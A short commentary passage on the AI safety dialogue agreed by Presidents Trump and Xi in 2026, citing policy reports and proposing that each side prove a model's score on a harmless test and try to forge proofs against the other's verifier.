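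At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue about AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that disputes over intent, access and verification could undermine it. The think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats proofs as one of three complementary approaches, alongside oversight and infrastructure monitoring, and calls for research that both countries can trust.

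Proving a model's score on an ordinary, harmless test would be a sensible first project. Neither side would have to reveal a strong model, and an open model would do for the first trial. Each side could write its own verifier and try to forge a proof that the other's verifier accepts. A successful forgery at that stage would be embarrassing but would do little harm, whereas the same mistake in a treaty could leave one side relying on a false claim.
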